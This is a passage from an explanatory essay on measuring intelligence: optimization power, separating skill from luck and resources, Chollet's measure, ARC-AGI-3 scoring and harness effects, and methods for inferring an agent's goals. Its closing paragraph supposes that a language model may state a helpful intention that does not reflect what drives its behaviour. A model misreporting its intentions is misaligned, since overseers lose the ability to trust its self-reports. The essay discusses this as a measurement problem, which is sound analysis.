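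Yudkowsky and Soares's account is close to Chen's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and benefit from the prediction. It avoids his problem of having an observer decide what counts as a benefit, because it uses the agent's own goal instead. But they give a rule only for scoring prediction, not steering. To score Alice's steering, one still has to know how she ranks the pizzas and how likely she would have been to get one she liked as much if the waiter had chosen.

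## How can intelligence be told apart from luck, resources and prior knowledge?

An agent can score well on a measure of success simply because it is rich. When Yudkowsky proposed optimization power in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* to ask how it differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone benefits from the engineers who designed it. That explains why money is useful, but it is no reason to credit the buyer with the engineers' intelligence.

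Patel, a podcast host, met the same objection in conversation after defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person said that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, closely followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that the definition makes Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He grants that such people are very competent, but thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many others cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him.

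Whether the definition favours Stalin depends on whether only the goals vary or the environment does too. From the Kremlin he could achieve a wide range of goals, such as ordering a canal, a symphony or an atomic bomb. But Legg and Hutter's version also varies the environment, and Stalin would have had no police or party if he had arrived alone in a foreign town. One reader of Patel's essay replied that AI may bring intelligence and power closer together, because thousands of copies of one system could work for the same goals. Intelligence would then be a source of power, but still distinct from it.

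Luck causes a similar problem. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million has achieved, by luck, a result worth about 23 bits of optimization power. Easy goals and easy surroundings also let people succeed without much intelligence. A person who wants only to watch television succeeds every evening. If we look only at whether people ate, the person who found a taco in Berkeley did as well as the one who found a taco in the desert.

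### Repeated trials, equal resources and substitutes

Averaging over repeated trials reduces the effect of luck. The lottery winner's chance next week is again one in ten million. A tester needs more trials when skill has less effect on the result. A reader of Yudkowsky's proposal pointed out that intelligence makes no difference in fair roulette, a little in blackjack and a great deal in chess. Suppose one player wins half of all games and a better one wins 60 per cent. After 25 games, chance alone typically moves a player's percentage by about 10 points, so the tester cannot reliably tell the two apart. After 400 games, chance moves the percentage by about 2.5 points, and the difference is clear.

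Repeating a trial doesn't remove the effect of wealth, because a rich person is still rich at the next trial. Some achievements also happen only once, and nobody can rerun the Russian Revolution to see how often Stalin would end up in power.

One can remove the advantage of wealth by giving every agent the same resources. IQ tests roughly do this by allowing everyone the same time and no calculators or helpers. But the ranking may then depend on how much everyone gets. If system A scores 50 after one hour and 55 after ten, while system B scores 40 and then 90, A ranks higher after one hour and B after ten. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky's fuller answer to Hanson, suggested treating the ability to use additional resources as a separate dimension of intelligence.

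The tester also has to decide what counts as a resource. Another reader proposed that a resource is anything that can serve several goals but becomes unavailable for the others once it is spent on one. Money and time qualify, but the ability to read does not, because reading a book doesn't use it up. This rule counts Stalin's police as a resource, but not his cunning. The trust that Patel emphasises is harder to classify, since a leader can draw on it many times but can still lose it.

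A more ambitious fix is to imagine a substitute in the agent's position and credit the agent only with the difference between their outcomes. A substitute who held the winning lottery ticket would also be rich, one who sat on the same sofa would enjoy the television just as much, and one who lived in the same city would also find lunch. This comparison therefore answers most of the objections. In terms of optimization power, the default becomes what would happen if someone else acted instead of the agent.

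The difficulty is deciding when the substitute should take over. Someone who replaced Stalin in 1940 would have inherited a state that obeyed its leader, while someone who replaced him in 1922, when he became general secretary of the Communist Party, would still have had to defeat Trotsky and several other rivals. Stalin gets more credit if the substitute takes over earlier, because some of the power he held in 1940 came from his own earlier scheming. The credit he gets also depends on whether the substitute is an average citizen or another ambitious revolutionary.

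Varying the goals prevents a person who wants only television from scoring well just by watching it. Legg and Hutter set the same goals for every agent, so this person would also have to plan a journey, win an argument and mend a bicycle. But varying the goals does not separate intelligence from wealth and power, which help with almost any goal. A rich person can pay a travel agent, a lawyer and a mechanic to do these three tasks.

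### The computational part

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This leaves out other things that help an agent succeed, such as muscles, money and official positions. Under this definition, having police who could arrest people would not count towards Stalin's intelligence, but working out whom to promote would.

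McCarthy's definition is probably the best short answer to the power objection, but it gives a tester no method for separating the computational part from everything else. A business plan might succeed 80 per cent of the time if it is clever and well funded, 10 per cent if it is only one of these, and 5 per cent if it is neither. Cleverness then adds 70 percentage points when there is money and 5 when there is none, so no fixed share of the success is due to cleverness. Other people may also do the computation. If a minister does the dictator's planning, the intelligence, under this definition, belongs to the minister, or perhaps to the government as a whole.

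Computation can itself be a resource. McCarthy observed that chess programs reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He took this as a sign that their designers did not understand how to play efficiently. He also admitted that intelligence had no solid definition independent of human intelligence, because nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. In an earlier note, *Defining intelligence* (1983), he had written that successful action may demonstrate understanding but is not identical with it. On this view, a tester has to infer the computational part from many results rather than from any single one.

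### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky answered Hanson with his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" requires success at many kinds of task, and "efficient" means that resources count against the agent. He suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. Without this adjustment, natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers because it produced eyes and wings, even though it took billions of years. He thought engineers given as much time and as many experiments would produce far better designs.

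Hanson replied that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and the arithmetic supports him. A program that makes a thousand random guesses will usually find an outcome worth about 10 bits. If it makes a million, it will usually find one worth about 20. The method is the same, but the bits per guess fall by a factor of about 500. Dividing by guesses would therefore make a program look more intelligent if it stopped early.

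Yudkowsky conceded much of this. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, both achieve the same number of bits per calculation. But he thought the second mind was probably much better designed, because it hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computation.

Hanson preferred a production function, an economist's formula for how output depends on each input. Suppose a trader's profit equals skill multiplied by the square root of capital. A trader with a skill of 2 and a capital of 100 makes 20, while one with a skill of 1 and a capital of 10,000 makes 100. Dividing profit by capital makes the first trader look 20 times as good as the second. Using the production function, we divide profit by the square root of capital instead, and correctly find that the first trader is twice as good.

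But the tester has to know the formula, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could find one for intelligence in general. Economists use market prices to add up different inputs, but he said this only leaves the job of valuing them to hedge funds. Prices also don't help in measuring the intelligence of the economy itself. Information is hard to quantify too, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of agents can't be ranked. That would again mean comparing agents with equal resources, and "dividing" would be little more than a reminder to consider those resources.

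### Scaling by difficulty

In *A Theory of Intelligences*, the biologist Michael Hochberg (2024) offers a way to account for easy goals and easy surroundings. He says intelligence can be expressed in units relative to a goal's difficulty, meaning the goal's complexity relative to the ability of the system pursuing it. He divides intelligence into solving, which reduces uncertainty about the next step, and planning, which breaks a complex goal into a sequence of smaller ones. An agent may reach its goal by solving alone, but planning the best route is not enough if it cannot take the steps.

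The television watcher now gets little credit, and a meal in the desert earns more than a meal in the city. But the credit depends on whose ability sets the difficulty. If "relative to" means a ratio, a goal with a complexity of 12 has a difficulty of 3 for an agent with an ability of 4, and a difficulty of 1 for an agent with an ability of 12. The weaker agent would then earn three times as much for the same result, which makes the ratio a poor measure of intelligence, though it may be a fair way to reward effort. Hochberg also allows a benchmark ability that is the same for everyone, which avoids the problem as long as people can agree on the benchmark.

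Hochberg also differs from McCarthy on outside help. He calls any support that was not part of a system at its beginning, such as technology or other people, a "proxy", and thinks a general theory of intelligence must include proxies. This makes sense for explaining how humans came to achieve so much, but someone who wants to compare two people still has to decide whether to count outside help such as their libraries.

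None of these repairs deals properly with what an agent already knew.

| Repair | Luck | Wealth and power | Easy goals | Easy surroundings | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Equal resources | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Substitute in the same position | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Varied goals | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Computational part only | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | No | Partly | Unclear |
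| Dividing by resources | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Scaling by difficulty | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### Chollet's measure

Prior knowledge is central to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a test of skill at a task does not measure intelligence, because developers can give a system that skill by building in the knowledge it needs or by training it on a practically unlimited number of examples. Either way, the score is weak evidence of how the system would handle something new.

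Chess misled people in much the way that Wang described for IQ tests. A person can play well only by learning the game, but a program may owe its skill to its programmers. Chollet thinks that people who call such a program intelligent confuse the process of intelligence with something the process produced. He says that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

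He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The measure has four main parts:

- The **scope** is the range of tasks on which one is judging the system. A system has no intelligence in general, only over some scope.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far a task goes beyond what the system has been prepared for. It is zero if the system only has to repeat an answer it was given.
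- **Prior knowledge** is the useful information the system had before it began learning the task.
- **Experience** is the useful information it received while learning.

Leaving out some details, such as the weight of each task, a system's credit for a task is

skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the scope.

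Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first started with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.3, so it scores (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The second started with 0.3 and needed 1.3, so it scores (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.3 + 1.3), or 0.25. They are equally skilled, but the first needed less information to reach that skill.

Chollet's measure handles Ned Block's machine, which converses by looking up stored replies, better than universal intelligence does. The programmers supplied every answer, so the machine never has to generalize and gets no credit. But a tester has to know what the programmers supplied, which is usually impossible to see from outside. Chollet's definitions also rely on the same theory of program length as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate their exact values.

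The formula counts only information. A system that studies one example for a year gets as much credit as one that studies it for a minute, if both learn equally well from it. Chollet treats efficiency in computation, time and energy as separate matters.

Chen objected to defining intelligence as efficient learning because children often learn better than adults. Chollet's formula strengthens this objection. If a child and an adult learn a new game equally quickly, the adult scores lower because the adult knew more to begin with. Someone hiring a surgeon cares about her skill and has no reason to mark her down for her years of training. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when we only want a system to perform a known task.

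### From puzzles to games

In the same paper, Chollet introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid.

The test controls the parts of Chollet's formula instead of measuring them. It gives the solver only a few examples of each puzzle, and the final puzzles are secret so that systems have to generalize. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and can be counted, so that additional knowledge gives little advantage. The test's scope is narrow because it contains only abstract puzzles.

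Developers can still prepare a system by training it on similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the secret puzzles of the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24 to 91 per cent in one year in a competition run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The scores do not show how much of this rise came from better learning and how much from better preparation. One small model trained from scratch reached 36 per cent on another set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which suggests that a system can solve some of these puzzles without being trained on text from the internet.

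ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a set of possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private games for competitions.

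The test also scores efficiency. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates efficiency of action with efficiency of learning, because a player who understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves on finding out how it works. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed a level on their first attempt, and *a* is the number the AI system used, the level score is

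min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for the level. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, a system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero.

*VISTA* (2026) explains that the level scores combine into a weighted average, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second, and so on. In a game with three levels, the weights add up to 6. Suppose a system finishes the first level in half the human number of actions, finishes the second in twice the human number, and fails the third. It gets (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6, or 27.5 per cent. The score for a game also cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the weights, here 50 per cent, so a system cannot make up for failing a hard level by using few actions on the easy ones.

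Because of the squaring, an ordinary person scores below 100 per cent. Someone who takes half the baseline number of actions on a level scores 115 per cent, and someone who takes twice the baseline scores 25 per cent, so their average is 70 per cent. In a July 2026 article, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

An action count also covers only experience gained during play. It leaves out an AI model's training, a person's years of playing video games, and any thinking between moves. People also see the game as a picture, while the models in OpenAI's tests received the grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims that performance on the test depends on perception, not planning. If so, some of the early difference between people and models was due to perception rather than learning.

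### One model, two scores

At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 per cent.

OpenAI suspected that the ARC-AGI-3 test understated its model's ability. A model in a test runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and some short notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed the settings so that the model kept its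 reasoning and the software summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

On 3 September the foundation published two results for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry its own notes forward. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories. Faisal reports the latest results, which the foundation released on 4 December.

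| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

Astra's two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. The adapter raised its score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent at the maximum setting, and from 54.8 to 99.9 per cent at the "high" setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with reasoning set to "none", far more than it scored in the standard harness at the maximum setting. If "none" means there was no private reasoning to keep, most of that gain must have come from something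 else, such as how the adapter handles long histories.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected efficiency of action to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could finish the games. But it found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, the model generally plays about as efficiently as a person. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

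Astra was efficient with actions but not with money. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it played each of the 55 semi-private games once. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. For now, a measure that divided success by cost would put the human testers well ahead.

### Crediting the model or its help

Whether 62.7 or 99.9 per cent is the fairer score for Astra depends partly on who it is being compared with. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and nobody counts that as outside help. A person who forgot it after every move would also do badly. The adapter therefore seems fairer than the standard harness for comparing Astra with people.

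The same reasoning applies to some other kinds of help. The foundation also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find its way, fight and predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tool, and ARC Prize treats this result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Astra deserves credit for writing the programs, but it also had a computer to run them on.

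The standard harness compares models by giving them all the same resources. It has the weakness of that approach, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when that reasoning is no longer available. Giving each model its own company's adapter avoids this problem, but the results then also depend on the skill of each company's software engineers.

One can also substitute a different model and run it in a good harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent to completing every level when it ran in a harness built by Nvidia. Strands Agents, the developer of another harness, claims 99.95 per cent for the same model. If these results hold up, a near-perfect score in a specialised harness does not show that Astra is better than Opus 5, although their scores still differ by more than 30 points in the standard harness.

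Many reports of Astra's launch, including TNW's by its own admission, compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 55 of the 92 points between these scores and the harness for 37. Changing the harness first could give a different split. OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score by 25 points on the public games, and if they did the same on the semi-private games, the harness would account for only 25 points and the model for 67. Like the clever business plan and its funding, the model and the harness each make the other more effective, so neither split is the true one. A company that buys the whole system may not need to divide the credit, but a researcher who wants to know how much the model itself improved can keep the harness the same and compare 7.8 with 62.7.

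## How can we know what a system intends?

ARC-AGI-3 defines what counts as winning each game, so testers can score a model without knowing the model's goal. Measuring how well outcomes match intentions, however, requires knowing the goal the system is actually acting on, which nobody can observe directly. If testers infer that goal from the results, the comparison may be circular.

### Painting the target around the arrow

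A measure that compares outcomes with intentions needs evidence of the intention other than the outcome itself. If a machine sets out five forks and we conclude from this alone that it intended to set out five, the machine is certain to get a perfect score. By the same reasoning, a stone that rolls into a ditch would also get a perfect score, because we would take reaching the ditch to be its goal.

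Every possible behaviour fully satisfies at least one goal, that of behaving in exactly that way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) expresses such a goal as a reward function that equals 1 whenever the system does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. Judged by this reward function, the system always achieves the best possible result.

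Optimization power, which measures how unlikely an outcome was by default, has the same problem. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a jumbled string of heads and tails. *Measuring Optimization Power* asks how we know that no mind wanted that string. If one did, the outcome had a probability of about one in a billion and scores 30 bits. Any other string would score the same if a mind had wanted it, so a tester who infers goals from outcomes cannot rank anything. The tester needs evidence about the goal from a source other than the outcome being scored.

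### The intentional stance

In *True believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) observed that we usually predict what other people will do by assuming that they have certain beliefs and desires, and expecting them to do what makes sense given both. He called this the intentional stance, and contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. We rarely take the physical stance towards people, which would mean calculating what their nerves and muscles will do.

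McCarthy's definition of intelligence mentions goals but doesn't explain what it takes to have one. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, uses Dennett's idea to explain this in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020). He counts a system as pursuing a goal if we understand it better by looking at its results than by looking at how it works inside. A thermostat therefore has a goal for someone who lives with it and can think of it as trying to keep the house warm, but not for someone repairing it, who needs to think about its switches and wires.

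On this view, whether a system has a goal, and therefore whether it is intelligent, depends partly on the observer. An engineer who understood a chess program completely might find it more useful to describe the program's mechanism than its goal, and would then have to say that it had no intelligence, even though it played just as well. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance even towards people, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine.

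Dennett thought such a mind would still miss something. In a passage that also appears in his book *The intentional stance*, a Martian predicts human affairs by physics alone, while an Earthling predicts them from what people want. The Earthling's forecasts come true however the details turn out, which would look like a miracle to the Martian. Dennett concluded that human behaviour has patterns that survive all sorts of physical disturbance, and that we describe these patterns when we talk about beliefs and desires. If he is right, the patterns exist whether or not an observer chooses to look for them.

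This also gives a reason to treat thermostats and animals differently. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes an animal that looks for food in many ways, each triggered by different sights and smells. "It wants food" covers all of these behaviours and nothing else, which no single chemical explanation does. An ordinary thermostat has one way of responding to cold, so a description of its mechanism covers everything it does.

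### When a goal shortens the description

Yudkowsky proposed a more exact test. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens by more than the length of that statement. The 30 coin flips fail this test because stating which string the supposed mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the string itself.

A taxi can pass this test, because stating where its driver is heading can save more bits than the statement takes. Suppose the taxi could go to any of 1,024 places, so reporting each destination takes 10 bits. Stating that the driver is heading for the airport and usually gets there takes 30 bits. After one trip to the airport, the statement has saved only about 10 bits. After 20 trips, all to the airport, it has saved about 200.

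A short description of a system's behaviour in terms of goals isn't enough to show that the system has them. We could say that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads, but it is simpler to say that it always does. Yudkowsky therefore adds that there must be no better description that avoids talk of goals. He expects goals to be the better explanation when we can predict the result but not the detailed steps. For example, a driver who finds a road closed takes another, and Romeo finds another way to Juliet when someone builds a wall between them. A two-headed coin also tumbles unpredictably and lands predictably, but we can explain the result by its two heads, without mentioning goals.

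In Yudkowsky's account, an observer uses some of the evidence to establish that a mind is present, some to work out what it wants, and some to work out how powerful it is. These conclusions must then predict the rest of the evidence. This suggests that we can avoid the circularity by inferring the driver's goal from the first ten trips and scoring only the next ten.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It takes a record of what a system observed and did at each step, and gives the probability that the system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device that merely reacts.

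In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis describes it by a table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall in front and the last move was up, go left". The agent hypothesis says that it is heading for one of the balloons and usually takes the best next step. Both allow for some mistakes. Each hypothesis gives the observed path a probability, averaged over all the tables or all the balloons. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

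P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

For example, if a path has a probability of 1 in 100 under the agent hypothesis and 1 in 1,000 under the device hypothesis, the probability that the system is an agent is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The odds were more than 200 million to one that the triangle was a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 940 to one that it was an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon. The odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because a table of reactions explained the long path even less well than a goal did. This shows that the method can detect a goal even when the triangle pursues it inefficiently.

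A system also does not have to plan ahead for us to describe it as having a goal. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that picks a move directly from the position on the board. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" describes it in a few words.

The results depend on which goals the researchers allow. They included only the four balloons, to avoid circular reasoning. If they had added the goal of running in circles, the circling triangle might have looked like an agent too. The method also compares only two hypotheses, so it can assign a high probability to one even when neither explains the path well. It gave a 92 per cent probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device.

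### A mouse looking for cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour indicates a given goal. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict the system's actions by assuming it pursues that goal than by guessing at random. To calculate it, we need to know how the system acts in each situation, what its actions bring about, and which goal to test.

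In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese to its left or right. To test whether the mouse wants the cheese, they build a model mouse that reaches the cheese with some fixed probability and is otherwise as random as possible. They choose the probability that best fits the real mouse's moves. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to those moves, minus the same average for random guessing.

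Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also does so 80 per cent of the time, and its average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always turns right gets the cheese half the time but scores 0, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help to predict its moves.

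A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because you can predict its moves from the cheese's location just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

If a goal could concern the mouse's own movements, the mouse that always turns right would get the highest possible score for wanting to turn right. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the tester choose what the goal may be about, such as who ends up with the cheese, and exclude the mouse's actions. They mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative. They also say that measuring how far a language model is aiming at the text it writes would not be very insightful, since the text is its action. But a system may look aimless if the tester did not think to measure what it is aiming at.

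They also tried the measure on a grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the best possible agent's score for its assigned goal fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming. The score stayed high when a computer searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so its behaviour fitted a goal of reaching only those squares. A tester who infers a goal this way may therefore find a narrower one than the agent was assigned.

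### Allowing for incompetence

The mouse that scores 0.19 may want cheese only a little, or it may want it very much but have a poor sense of smell. In *Focus*, the blogger adamShimi (2020) wanted to separate how strongly a system pursues a goal from how well it can achieve it. For example, AlphaGo consistently loses to its successor AlphaZero, but it would be odd to say that AlphaGo stops trying to win when it faces a better player.

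His proposed measure, focus, is a number for how hard a system is trying to reach a given goal. To calculate it, one defines a reward for reaching the goal and collects all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from that reward, including those from incomplete training. The closer the system's behaviour is to one of these policies, the higher its focus.

For example, in a corridor of ten squares with the goal at the right-hand end, a fully trained learner moves right from every square, while a half-trained one still moves left from three of them. A system that behaves exactly like the half-trained learner has the highest possible focus, even if it gets stuck and never reaches the goal. Focus is lower for a system that differs from every policy in the collection on four squares.

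It is hard to decide how much training to require. With no minimum, any behaviour could be the starting point of a learner that stopped immediately, so every system would count as fully focused on every goal. adamShimi suggested requiring enough training for the learner to have updated its estimate of every situation at least once. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with an example in which someone who likes sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A learner that had already met every situation would have known to avoid the fruit, so the person would count as less focused merely for not knowing how it tasted. adamShimi accepted the objection and came to doubt that reinforcement learning was the right basis for the measure.

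Joe Collman raised a different problem. A system that fetches bananas is also fully focused on the goal "fetch bananas or beat me at chess". adamShimi proposed giving less weight to goals that are easier to satisfy. Collman preferred to test the system in other settings, such as a room with no bananas and a chessboard on which it could win in one move. If it ignores the board, it probably never had the broader goal.

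Another commenter, xuan, described a program that infers goals even from failed attempts by modeling agents as planning ahead with limited computation and replanning as they go. It models skill at searching for a plan separately from effort spent searching, so an agent can be bad at planning but still be trying hard.

### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it by behaviour alone. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, even if only by ignoring it.

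At least three absurd accounts therefore fit every person's behavior perfectly. The person may want nothing and act entirely from habit. She may be perfectly rational and want to do whatever she does. Or she may be perfectly irrational and always choose what she wants least.

Such accounts are contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are among the simplest. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the absurd ones add almost nothing to this. A sensible account also has to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of what those people wanted would have to include such details. The claim that sensible accounts are always more complicated is still a conjecture.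 But reversing both the goal and the planner provably adds very little complexity, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

This result is compatible with Yudkowsky's test, which also relies on short descriptions, because the observers know different things. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, while the taxi passenger has seen only a few trips and can predict much more by guessing the destination. The test can therefore justify treating the driver as having a goal, but it can't rule out that he hates the airport and always does the opposite of what he wants, because that account makes the same predictions.

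Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show that opposite goals can lead to the same action. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if her opponent Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them.

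### Assumptions that restore an answer

To infer what a system intends, an observer has to make assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Economists often assume that people choose what they prefer. This works well for many purchases, but it implies that someone who misses a train wanted to miss it.

A weaker assumption is that people make mistakes at random, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. MacDermott and colleagues' model mouse behaves this way. The assumption fails when people keep making the same mistake. A smoker who wants to quit but lights a cigarette every morning will look like someone who wants to smoke. Researchers can instead assume particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate pleasure, but then they have to know which biases to include.

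The other methods also depend on such assumptions. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent wants one of four balloons and mostly takes the best step towards it. adamShimi assumes that an agent's mistakes resemble those of a learner. People agree about one another's motives fairly often, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that we share assumptions we did not learn from observation alone.

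With assumptions of this kind, further observations become useful. If Alice can see that Bob has a weak hand and calls, most of us would conclude that she wants the money. We could also look inside Alice. If she were a program that estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, she would clearly want the money. But a programmer can give a variable any name, so we would first have to establish that the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. This would be harder in a brain or a neural network, where the parts have no labels.

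These assumptions are a particular problem for measuring intelligence, because to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour we have to assume something about its competence, which is what we wanted to measure. If we assume that the machine with the forks is highly competent, we will conclude that it wanted five and give it full marks. If we assume that it counts badly, we can conclude that it wanted six and mark it down. Testers who use an inferred goal should therefore say how much competence they assumed, and preferably judge that competence on tasks where the goal is clear.

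### Asking the system

Asking a system what it intends would be much easier than inferring it from behavior. If the system states its goal in advance, nobody can fit the goal to the outcome. For example, if an archer names a target before shooting, we can tell whether the arrow missed it.

People are not entirely reliable about their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, which used a well-known puzzle about rational choice, some participants changed their minds about which gamble was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. People also tend not to notice their own biases. If someone says she meant to save money this year but spent it all, she may have had that goal and failed, or she may never have acted on it. Her statement is good evidence of what she thinks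 she ought to want, but weaker evidence of what motivated her.

Developers train language models to write the kind of text that people write or approve of, and most people would expect a model asked about its intentions to answer, "I was trying to help." The model could write that sentence whether or not it describes anything that affected its behaviour. Writing the sentence is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. We can infer what the model wants from its answer only if we assume that it is honest and knows its own workings.

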